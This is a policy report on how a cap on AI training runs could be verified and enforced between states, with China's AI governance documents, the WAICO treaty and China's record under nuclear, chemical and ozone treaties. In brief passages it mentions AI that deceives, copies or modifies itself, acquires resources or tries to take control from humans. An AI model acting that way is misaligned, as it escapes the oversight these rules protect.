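# Enforcing international rules on AI, and China's part in them

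## What it means to enforce a rule between states

International rules on artificial intelligence are commitments that governments make to one another about how their companies and agencies build, test and use AI systems. Governments have made several since 2023, nearly all of them voluntary. Researchers have proposed much stricter ones, including a limit on the size of the systems anyone may develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues for acting jointly because some dangers cross borders (easier access to weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI) and a state that holds back alone may give its rivals a strategic advantage. A joint rule removes the worry about rivals only if each state has reason to believe the others will keep it.

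Inside a country, a company that breaks the law can expect police, courts and fines. States have no police force over them. The closest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise military action, but member states have to carry out the sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, shows how little power an inspectorate has of its own. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a state to the Security Council, and that the agency's authority ends with that referral.

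An AI rule will therefore hold only if the parties want to keep it, fear what the others would do after a breach, or cannot breach it without being detected. The third condition depends on the second, because detection deters a party only if it has consequences, even if the only one is a loss of reputation.

### A cap on training runs

In a simple case, two states agree that nobody on their territory will carry out a training run above a certain size. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses such a cap as its model rule, as do several earlier proposals.

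Training is the stage at which a developer turns data into a working model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them again and again until the model's outputs fit the data. All of this comes down to additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total over the whole run, the run's compute, is its size. For language models a common approximation is

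C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each piece of text and D is the number of pieces (tokens, roughly fragments of words) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.3 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, lists V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴. For Grok 4, which the American company xAI brought out in July 2025, its estimate is 5 × 10²⁶, about 150 times as much, though it marks that figure as speculative.

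Ordinary processors can't do arithmetic on this scale, so developers use AI chips, specialised processors that work in parallel by the thousand. Analysts often convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 of them for about five months. The need for so many chips makes a cap conceivable, because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and a building full of them is hard to hide. Baker and colleagues study only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months.

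### Compliance, verification and enforcement

A state complies with an agreement when it does what it agreed to do. Under the cap, a state complies if every training run on its territory stays below the limit, whether or not anyone abroad can tell. Companies do most of the training, so a government must control its own developers to comply, and that usually takes a domestic law.

A state can also comply fully with a rule that achieves little. Finke points out that a cap would not stop AI from improving, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Compliance with the cap does not show that it is low enough or the right sort of rule.

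Verification means gathering the evidence that lets one state judge whether another is complying. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared runs were what it claimed and that it carried out no others, in either known or hidden data centres. The second task is harder because it means proving an absence. A state might also refuse to admit inspectors, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation from such a refusal.

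Enforcement is what other states do to deter, stop or penalise a violation. If one party exceeds the cap, the other might protest, resume its own large runs, cut off the supply of chips, impose sanctions or, at the extreme, attack the data centre. Finke mentions a more ambitious design, which nobody has built, in which the parties hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt a run by withholding them. Without such a system, Finke assumes, great powers would feel only minor material pressure to comply, and cheating would mainly damage their reputation. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and it is less likely to hold the more a violator depends on other states.

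In practice the three do not always occur together, as the cases in Wasil and colleagues show. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to it until defectors exposed the programme. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, having already halted inspections. Both governments said they would stay within the numerical limits, and perhaps they did, but the means of checking were gone. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while IAEA reports still found Iran in compliance. Iran then began to reduce its compliance. A state weighing an AI agreement therefore also has to ask whether keeping the rule would spare it punishment.

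### How a state becomes bound

Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, and states consent in stages. A government's representative first signs the text, which normally signals an intention to join and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state ratifies the treaty later, by formally accepting it as binding after completing its own constitutional procedure. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify. The treaty takes effect once enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it.

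A state can sign a treaty and leave it unratified indefinitely. China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until both do, so it is still not in force.

Two governments could ratify a cap on training runs and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre, where they might see trade secrets or military work. States have accepted intrusive inspection before, most notably of nuclear sites. Finke attributes this to how strongly leaders believed in the danger. President Kennedy, for example, reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke then assumes that states willing to negotiate over AI would probably be as convinced of its danger, which is a lot to assume. A government can negotiate to slow a rival down, or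 to look responsible, without fearing AI enough to admit inspectors.

Besides treaties, governments can sign declarations, which record their stated intentions but create no legal duty, so a country that signs one and does nothing afterwards breaks no law. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, over 20 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that many AI risks are international and best addressed through cooperation.

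A national law with foreign reach needs no consent from the foreign state, because it acts on companies that want access to a market or a technology. American export controls on AI chips, for example, cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A declaration would express the hope that nobody exceeds the training cap, a treaty would oblige its parties not to exceed it, and a national law might deny chips to any company that did. The national law would have real force, but only while the company needed the chips, and the foreign government would have made no commitment.

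### Why China is central

China is second to the United States in AI, and the size of the American lead determines how long the United States could restrain itself if China did not. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

How large is the lead? CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put it at about eight months after evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

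p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). DeepSeek's model came out at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. The American model that performed most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own published results imply a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is preferable in some respects, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and two of them use tasks that are not public, which makes them harder to train for. But CAISI belongs to one of the two competitors, so it matters that others get similar answers with different methods. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on its general capability index and counts back to the last time the best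 American score was no higher. By this measure, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months.

More recent estimates are mostly similar. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.2's successor is six to seven months behind. It adds that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens access to rented chips and American companies make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but that comparison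 does not separate models by country.

Other analysts say that the gap has all but vanished. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent in October, based on scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark. But a small difference in score can take months to make up, and its size depends heavily on the test. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a leading Chinese model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Six to eight months seems a fair working estimate of the gap for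 2026, though it describes general capability and may be wrong for any particular skill.

The gap in chips is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If that is right, China has at most about 6 percent of the world total, since other countries own chips too. Any such figure depends on what is counted, because Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, as Tom's Hardware reports. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips and memory. Chinese hardware is improving, but Blablová and Rahman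 (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, still saw major bottlenecks in mid-2025.

The shortage gives the United States leverage over China on a cap, because China's developers want chips that Washington can withhold. It also means that a cap might constrain American companies first. The largest Chinese training run that Epoch AI lists for 2025 used an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a small fraction of Grok 4's total. A limit between those two totals would not have constrained Chinese developers at the time. A limit low enough to constrain both sides would have left the American side with far more idle hardware, ready for use if the agreement collapsed.

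China and the United States are two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto sanctions or the use of force. Inspectors' findings could lead to UN sanctions on either country, as the IAEA's did for Iran, only if that country chose not to use its veto. Other states will therefore have to act outside the Council to enforce an AI rule against China or the United States.

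### What exists today

No state has accepted an international limit on its AI development that others may inspect. The declarations from Bletchley and the summits after it are voluntary. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence and has no provision for inspectors. China took no part in negotiating it. The European Union's AI Act imposes fines and covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but it does not bind the US or Chinese governments. China and other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) by treaty in July 2026, and in September China agreed to talks with the United States that the US government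 calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

A working cap depends first on states being willing to accept it, because a state that has not consented owes nothing and can keep inspectors out. The drafters can write only what China, the United States and the other parties would accept, and the text has to specify something that an outsider can measure. The next step is to detect possible violations. Evidence rarely settles a case by itself, so somebody must have the authority to decide whether a suspicious data centre amounts to a breach. The other parties then choose how to respond, and a government considering whether to cheat will have tried to predict their response long before.

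## What China says it would accept

China's government has set out its position on international AI rules in three main documents: an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, a 2025 action plan and the 2026 treaty that founds WAICO. In them, China accepts that AI needs international rules and that people must keep AI systems under their control, and a negotiator could build on both points. China does not offer in any of the documents to limit its own training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

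### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023 at a forum for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Under these principles, every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and companies that supply AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they supply. China opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the disruption of supply chains by "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase it commonly uses for American sanctions and export controls. It supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

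The Initiative is most specific about safety. China calls for tests graded by level of risk, and wants developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. An advocate of verification would choose similar terms. But the Initiative does not specify who would do the reviewing, and it most likely means each country's own authorities.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full text, in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins by calling AI an international public good. Most of its 13 points concern the spread of AI: digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, and training for poorer countries. One deals with safety and proposes risk assessments, shared information about threats, and arrangements for emergencies. On the same day, Premier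 Li Qiang proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

In the Action Plan, China also backed two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly set up a month later in resolution 79/325 (2025). One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the other is a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI. Neither can inspect anything or give orders. A July draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limits both bodies to non-military AI.

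### The WAICO agreement

The treaty is the only one of the three documents that legally binds China. Russia's foreign ministry has published the text. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who advises on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the treaty's main provisions in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority").

WAICO's only permanent organs are a council and a secretariat. The council makes the decisions and elects its own chairperson. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that the agreement gives no further detail about what the chairperson may do. Each member state has one vote. The council first seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority. It can do so only in plenary session with at least two-thirds of all members present, a quorum that Magliveras thinks may cause problems early on.

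If all 38 states that had signed by August became members, the quorum would be 26. If the majority is counted among the states present, 18 votes could pass a decision, and China would have no veto. China has therefore accepted, at least on paper, an AI organisation in which other states can outvote it. But the risk to China is small. China proposed the organisation and hosts it in Shanghai, no G7 or EU state has joined, and the council has little power to do anything a member would object to.

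The money comes from annual contributions by members, from joint projects and, if the council approves, from voluntary gifts by states, companies and individuals. Sytnik points out that the agreement sets no ceiling on what one donor may give and requires no public register of gifts. A wealthy state or company could gain considerable influence over the secretariat without extra votes.

The only concrete duty Sytnik describes for WAICO members is the annual contribution. She describes no power to inspect a member, rule that it has broken an obligation or penalise it. Members settle disputes through consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. WAICO aims to help align technical standards, but it has no permanent, independent body of scientific experts. Its other main functions are to make different countries' systems work together and to support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial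 Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. WAICO could host talks on a cap on training runs, but it would need a new agreement to police one.

The agreement covers only civilian AI. This is a serious gap for a cap on training runs, because civilian and military developers use the same chips and methods. A state could put a large run outside the organisation's remit by moving it to a military data centre. The UN bodies have the same limit, so China is not alone in wanting it, and the United States very likely wants it too.

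Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, presented the quick ratification as proof of China's sincerity and argued that cooperation on AI governance cannot wait. The speed is weaker evidence than the newspaper suggests, because the agreement requires so little. China has still not ratified the nuclear test-ban treaty, which would constrain its weapons programme.

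Russia has also accepted the agreement, by a government decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement itself entered into force the same day, but that may be only the decree's date.

### What the recurring terms would allow

China repeats the same few ideas in nearly everything it publishes on the subject. They are vague enough to suit many kinds of institution, and each would shape an oversight body differently.

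Equal sovereignty is the most restrictive. It fits a body that treats all its members alike and acts with their consent. It would rule out a regime in which the United States and its allies inspected China and nobody inspected them, and it makes surprise inspections hard to accept. A state could still agree to admit inspectors, since doing so is an exercise of its sovereignty. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China and Russia, has adopted similar language. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a passage that makes respect for national sovereignty the basis for coordinating rules and standards. Coordination on that basis leaves each government to apply the rules at home.

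A central role for the UN would give an oversight body wide membership and legitimacy. It would also let China and the United States veto any penalty that went through the Security Council. A UN body could still gather evidence and publish findings, which other states could act on separately.

China is less strict about the UN's role in practice than in its statements. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the founding ceremony and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a natural development of the 2023 Initiative. If China can build an AI organisation outside the UN when it likes the terms, it has no strong grounds for rejecting a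 two-country agreement just because the UN does not run it.

China's most concrete promises concern development in poorer states. In July 2026 Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. In November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Yicai, 2026). An oversight body could serve this aim by offering members access to models or computing power, which could also reward compliance. A cap that froze the present ranking of countries would not serve it. Most poorer states could never afford a training run large enough to break the cap, but they might still resent a rule that reserved the strongest existing models for two countries.

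China's commitment to human control is the best basis for a safety rule. It could justify a ban on systems that operators cannot shut down, or a requirement to test before release whether they can. It gives less support to a cap on computing power, because China could answer that a large model under firm control satisfies the principle. To argue for a cap, a drafter would have to persuade Beijing that nobody can show that a model beyond a certain size is under control.

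China's opposition to technology blocs and export controls is a complaint about American policy, but it also bears directly on enforcement. At the July conference Xi warned against stretching the concept of national security too far, which The Business Times' *Waico* takes as a rebuke to Washington. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* adds that he openly criticised limits on advanced chip exports. Taken literally, this position would rule out cutting chip supplies, the most obvious penalty for a violation. China might accept that penalty if a treaty spelled it out and applied it to every party, because it would no longer be unilateral, but this is untested.

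The United States leads its own bloc, Pax Silica, an alliance on the supply of chips and AI. Kazakhstan joined it in June 2026 before becoming a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states which join the Chinese system may lose their place in the American one. If Washington acts on that draft, a third country that wanted to take part in a joint oversight body could be unable to belong to both blocs.

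### Which texts China has signed

China's record on other AI texts is mixed, and so is America's.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
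| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Signed | Did not sign |

Only the last of these is a treaty. One explanation for China's choices is that it signs general statements but holds back when a text becomes more specific. That would explain why it did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, whose signatories agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe. It would also explain why China did not endorse the military blueprint of September 2024, which went further than the call to action it had endorsed in The Hague.

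The venue may matter to China as much as the content. When reporters asked about the military blueprint, China's foreign ministry replied that a delegation had attended and explained China's principles, but it named no particular objection. Two months later Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was evidently willing to endorse human control over the most dangerous military decision in a statement it had negotiated directly with Washington. It has less say in a text that South Korea or Spain has drafted with Western partners, and it gets less credit for the result.

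Chinese companies have sometimes gone further than their government. In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, a leading developer, joined American and European companies in promising to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set. The promise is voluntary and no inspector checks it, but Beijing did not prevent Zhipu from making it.

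### Whether Beijing could make its own companies comply

If China accepted a cap on training runs, its government would have to enforce the cap on its own developers and on the provinces that host their data centres.

China already regulates AI services closely. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. The company describes its training data and safety measures, and tests the model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must assemble at least 2,000 test questions across 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The regulator's provincial office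 examines the file first and passes it to Beijing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

This gives the state a register of developers, as well as officials who are used to examining models. But the filing comes too late to enforce a training cap, because the duty begins only when a company offers a service to the public in China. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A developer could finish an enormous training run, use the model only internally or abroad, and never file. The test also concentrates on a model's output. Under the 2024 standard, developers should pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of these.

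China would therefore need a new rule that applied before training began. It has the means to enforce one. State-owned companies run the electricity grid, and large data centres need official approval for land and power. The central government has also shown that it can stop a powerful company at short notice. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after the company listed in New York. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan.

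Those cases also show that enforcement in China tends to come in campaigns that follow the leadership's current priorities. A training cap would need steady enforcement for years, even when the leadership cared more about growth or catching up with American developers.

Local governments are another difficulty. Provincial and city officials do much of the work of carrying out Beijing's national rules, and their careers depend partly on investment and growth. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. The central government made progress after it sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

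Provinces face similar temptations with AI. Anhui has long supported the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built much of its development strategy on data centres. A province might well help a favoured company disguise what its chips were doing. The comparison with pollution is limited, though, because China has thousands of factories but only a few sites that could host a training run near the frontier, and central inspectors could visit all of those sites regularly. A province would find it easier to shelter many small clusters than one large one.

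China has no single safety institute with powers over developers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It serves as a counterpart to the British and American institutes and has staff who could help design tests. Neither it nor the American institute, CAISI, can order a company to stop training, and no US federal law caps training runs. If both governments signed an agreement today, Beijing could probably restrain its companies sooner than Washington could.

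### Regulators without independence

Several treaty proposals assume that each country will have a regulator free from political control. One of them, *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. In its plan, national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would license developers, and could halt training runs or dissolve companies that broke the rules.

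China has no independent AI regulator and is unlikely to create one. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, and the other agencies that deal with AI answer to ministries under Party leadership. Critics of the ControlAI design have argued that a treaty should require competence and verifiability in China rather than independence. Their model is China's civil nuclear industry, where Party-led agencies regulate power stations and work alongside IAEA inspectors.

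The first half of this argument seems right. A treaty that required independence would exclude China from the start. The American record is also more mixed than the proposal implies, since the Trump administration has claimed presidential control over agencies that Congress designed to be independent.

Competence is a more doubtful substitute, because it guards against violations by companies and provinces but not against those Beijing orders. A skilled regulator that answers to the leadership will enforce the cap well as long as the leadership wants it. If the leadership decides to cheat, the same officials know where inspectors look and how to prepare convincing records. Party committees inside companies, which some see as a channel for safety rules, could just as easily pass on an instruction to hide a training run.

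Only outside verification deals with that case, and here the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so it chooses which civil sites to offer for inspection, and its military sites stay closed. IAEA inspections in China show that Chinese agencies can work with foreign inspectors, but not that China would open a site it wanted to hide.

Verification cannot fully replace independent institutions. In the United States, an employee can take evidence of a violation to a journalist, a court or a member of Congress. China has whistleblowers too, but they run far greater risks and have fewer places to go. Under identical inspections, China could therefore learn more about American companies than the United States learned about Chinese ones. The United States would probably ask for extra inspections in China to make up the difference, and China would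 object on grounds of equal sovereignty. A treaty might avoid this dispute by setting inspections for both sides at the level needed for the more closed country, but American companies would then face more intrusion than their government needed for its own purposes.

### What China wants

Analysts disagree about why China takes part in AI governance. One view is that it wants influence over the rules and relief from American controls. Sytnik sees WAICO as the continuation of a long campaign to spread Chinese standards, in which China proposes norms, places its experts and companies in standards bodies, and writes its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. She adds that WAICO may become a bargaining chip with the United States. The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape the way much of the world uses AI even without formal authority, though many in the West dismiss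 it as theatre.

The membership partly supports this view but also shows the limits of China's influence. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African and 12 Asian countries among the first members, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined, though all four are associated with BRICS. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention WAICO.

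Other analysts think China's fear of losing control over AI is real and growing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued in 2024 that concern about catastrophic risks had spread quickly from a few prominent scientists into elite policy debate. He pointed to a Party decision that July which called for a system to oversee AI safety. Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, made a similar case in 2025, citing a rapid increase in Chinese safety standards and research.

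Several official statements since then support them. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response. He was speaking to a domestic audience, so he was unlikely to be trying to impress foreigners. A safety framework from a national standards committee, first published in 2024, even describes AI that acquires resources by itself and tries to take control from humans.

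Still, China could easily say these things whether it wanted influence or feared AI, and most of what it has done so far fits either motive. A government that wanted influence would found WAICO, but so might one that feared AI and wanted its own forum to discuss it. A demand for chips in return for a cap would not show which motive China had, because a government that feared AI would bargain too.

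Choices in which the two motives conflict would be better evidence. Open-weight models are the clearest example. They are China's best means of spreading its technology, and support for open-source AI is among WAICO's functions. But once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall it or make other people keep its safeguards. If Beijing stopped a leading Chinese developer from releasing a model because of what the model could do, it would give up influence for the sake of safety. A rule that required tests for loss of control before a large training run, with power to stop the run, would be nearly as strong evidence, because it would slow Chinese companies without getting China any chips in return. An offer to let foreign experts examine a Chinese laboratory before other countries opened theirs would be nearly as strong too.

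The two motives can coexist, and the present evidence fits a government that is worried about AI and even more worried about falling behind. Knowing the exact mixture would not settle how China would act on a treaty. If it mainly wanted relief from chip controls, it could still keep to a cap faithfully as long as the relief continued. It could also sincerely fear AI and still refuse inspectors, because it feared American spies as well.

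## How China has behaved under other international rules

China's record under other agreements is better evidence of whether it would keep an AI treaty than its motives are, especially where someone outside its government measured the results. China has kept many of these agreements, including some that cost it money. It has been least dependable where it saw a risk to its security or to the Communist Party's standing, and it would probably see a cap on AI training as such a risk.

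### Nuclear safeguards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five states, including China, keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The five have no such duty, but each has volunteered some civilian sites.

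China was the last of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to offer civilian nuclear sites for international inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that a Chinese delegate surprised the IAEA's annual conference in 1985 by offering "some of its civilian nuclear installations". The resulting agreement took effect in 1989. Its text, published in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), leaves China with a great deal of control. China draws up the list of eligible sites and can add or remove sites as it sees fit. The IAEA chooses which listed sites to inspect. China can object to any individual inspector, though the agency's board may take up the matter if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. China can also withdraw material from an inspected site by notifying the agency,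 which ends safeguards on that material. If China considers a design especially sensitive, the agency has to study it in China. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice if it decides, after consultation, that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

Inspectors in China therefore check only whether material has left a selected site without notice. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports that they worked at ten facilities across all five nuclear-weapon states. The agency concluded that the material at the selected Chinese sites had stayed in peaceful use, or that China had withdrawn it as the agreement permits. It reported no breach at the selected sites for 2024 either. For 74 other states, which have full safeguards and an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access, the agency could conclude that all the nuclear material in the country was in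 peaceful use. It has no basis for concluding the same about China or the other four nuclear-weapon states.

In 2002, China became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an additional protocol into force. But the five nuclear-weapon states' protocols serve partly to help the IAEA check other countries, for instance by giving it information about nuclear exports.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims that China has strictly fulfilled its NPT obligations. The IAEA's findings at the selected sites are consistent with that claim, but China's exports are harder to reconcile with it. In 1995 a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets, a component of the centrifuges that enrich uranium, for a laboratory outside safeguards. The United States discovered the sale and considered sanctions, but decided against them after China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside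 safeguards.

China has been less forthcoming about plutonium, where its only commitment is voluntary. In 1997, China and eight other countries agreed to tell the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium they held. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) says that China last reported its stock for the end of 2016, when it held 40.9 kilograms. By March 2026, China had filed no reports for 2017 to 2024. Russia was still filing, though it had halted inspections under New START.

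China stopped publishing its plutonium figure at about the time other governments had most reason to want it. China was rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal and building two fast reactors, a type that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Russia helped China with the reactors on condition that they be used peacefully. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, doubts that Russia would know if China broke this condition, or would risk its other nuclear business with China by objecting. There is no public proof that China has diverted any plutonium.

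### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fairer test than nuclear safeguards, because it gives all its members the same duties. They must declare and destroy any chemical weapons, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. China joined when the convention took effect in 1997. It declared former weapons production facilities, and the OPCW confirmed that they were no longer used as such facilities. Inspectors have since made hundreds of visits to plants in China's very large chemical industry, and the OPCW has never found China in violation.

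These inspections carry some risk of exposing Chinese companies' trade secrets. But China also gains from the convention, which obliges Japan to destroy, under international supervision, the hundreds of thousands of chemical munitions its army abandoned in China in 1945. Japan has missed several deadlines, so China often appears at the OPCW as the injured party.

The US State Department has nevertheless declined in recent years to certify that China complies. It cites Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people, and China rejects the accusation. Under the convention, any member can test such a claim by requesting a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice, which the accused state has no right to refuse. Wasil and colleagues list these inspections among the OPCW's main powers, but no state has ever requested one. China's good record at its declared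 industrial plants therefore does not settle the American doubts, which concern laboratories that OPCW inspectors have never visited to check such claims.

### The return of a banned gas

Outsiders detected a violation of the Montreal Protocol in China without entering the country. The 1987 treaty phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it banned worldwide production of one of them, CFC-11, from 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas to make insulating foam. The treaty relies mainly on each government to report its country's production, and China reported that its CFC-11 production had ended.

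In May 2018 scientists announced that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years. A second team, led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park, traced much of the increase to eastern China, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* explains. It used air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The method can be written as

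y = b + Hx + ε

where y is the set of concentrations measured at the stations, b is the level in clean background air, x is the unknown emissions from each area and ε is error. H comes from simulations of the weather. It gives the amount by which a tonne of gas released in each area would raise the reading at each station. The researchers then worked backwards to the emissions that best fitted the readings, using several independent versions of the calculation.

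They found that the increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei, the same two provinces where officials had disabled air-pollution monitors. Eastern China emitted about 7,200 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012, much of it presumably from foam that companies had made legally before the ban. Emissions roughly doubled to about 15,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017, then fell to 5,000, give or take 1,000, by 2019. Science News reports that eastern China accounted for about half of the illegal emissions worldwide and about 60 percent of the later decline.

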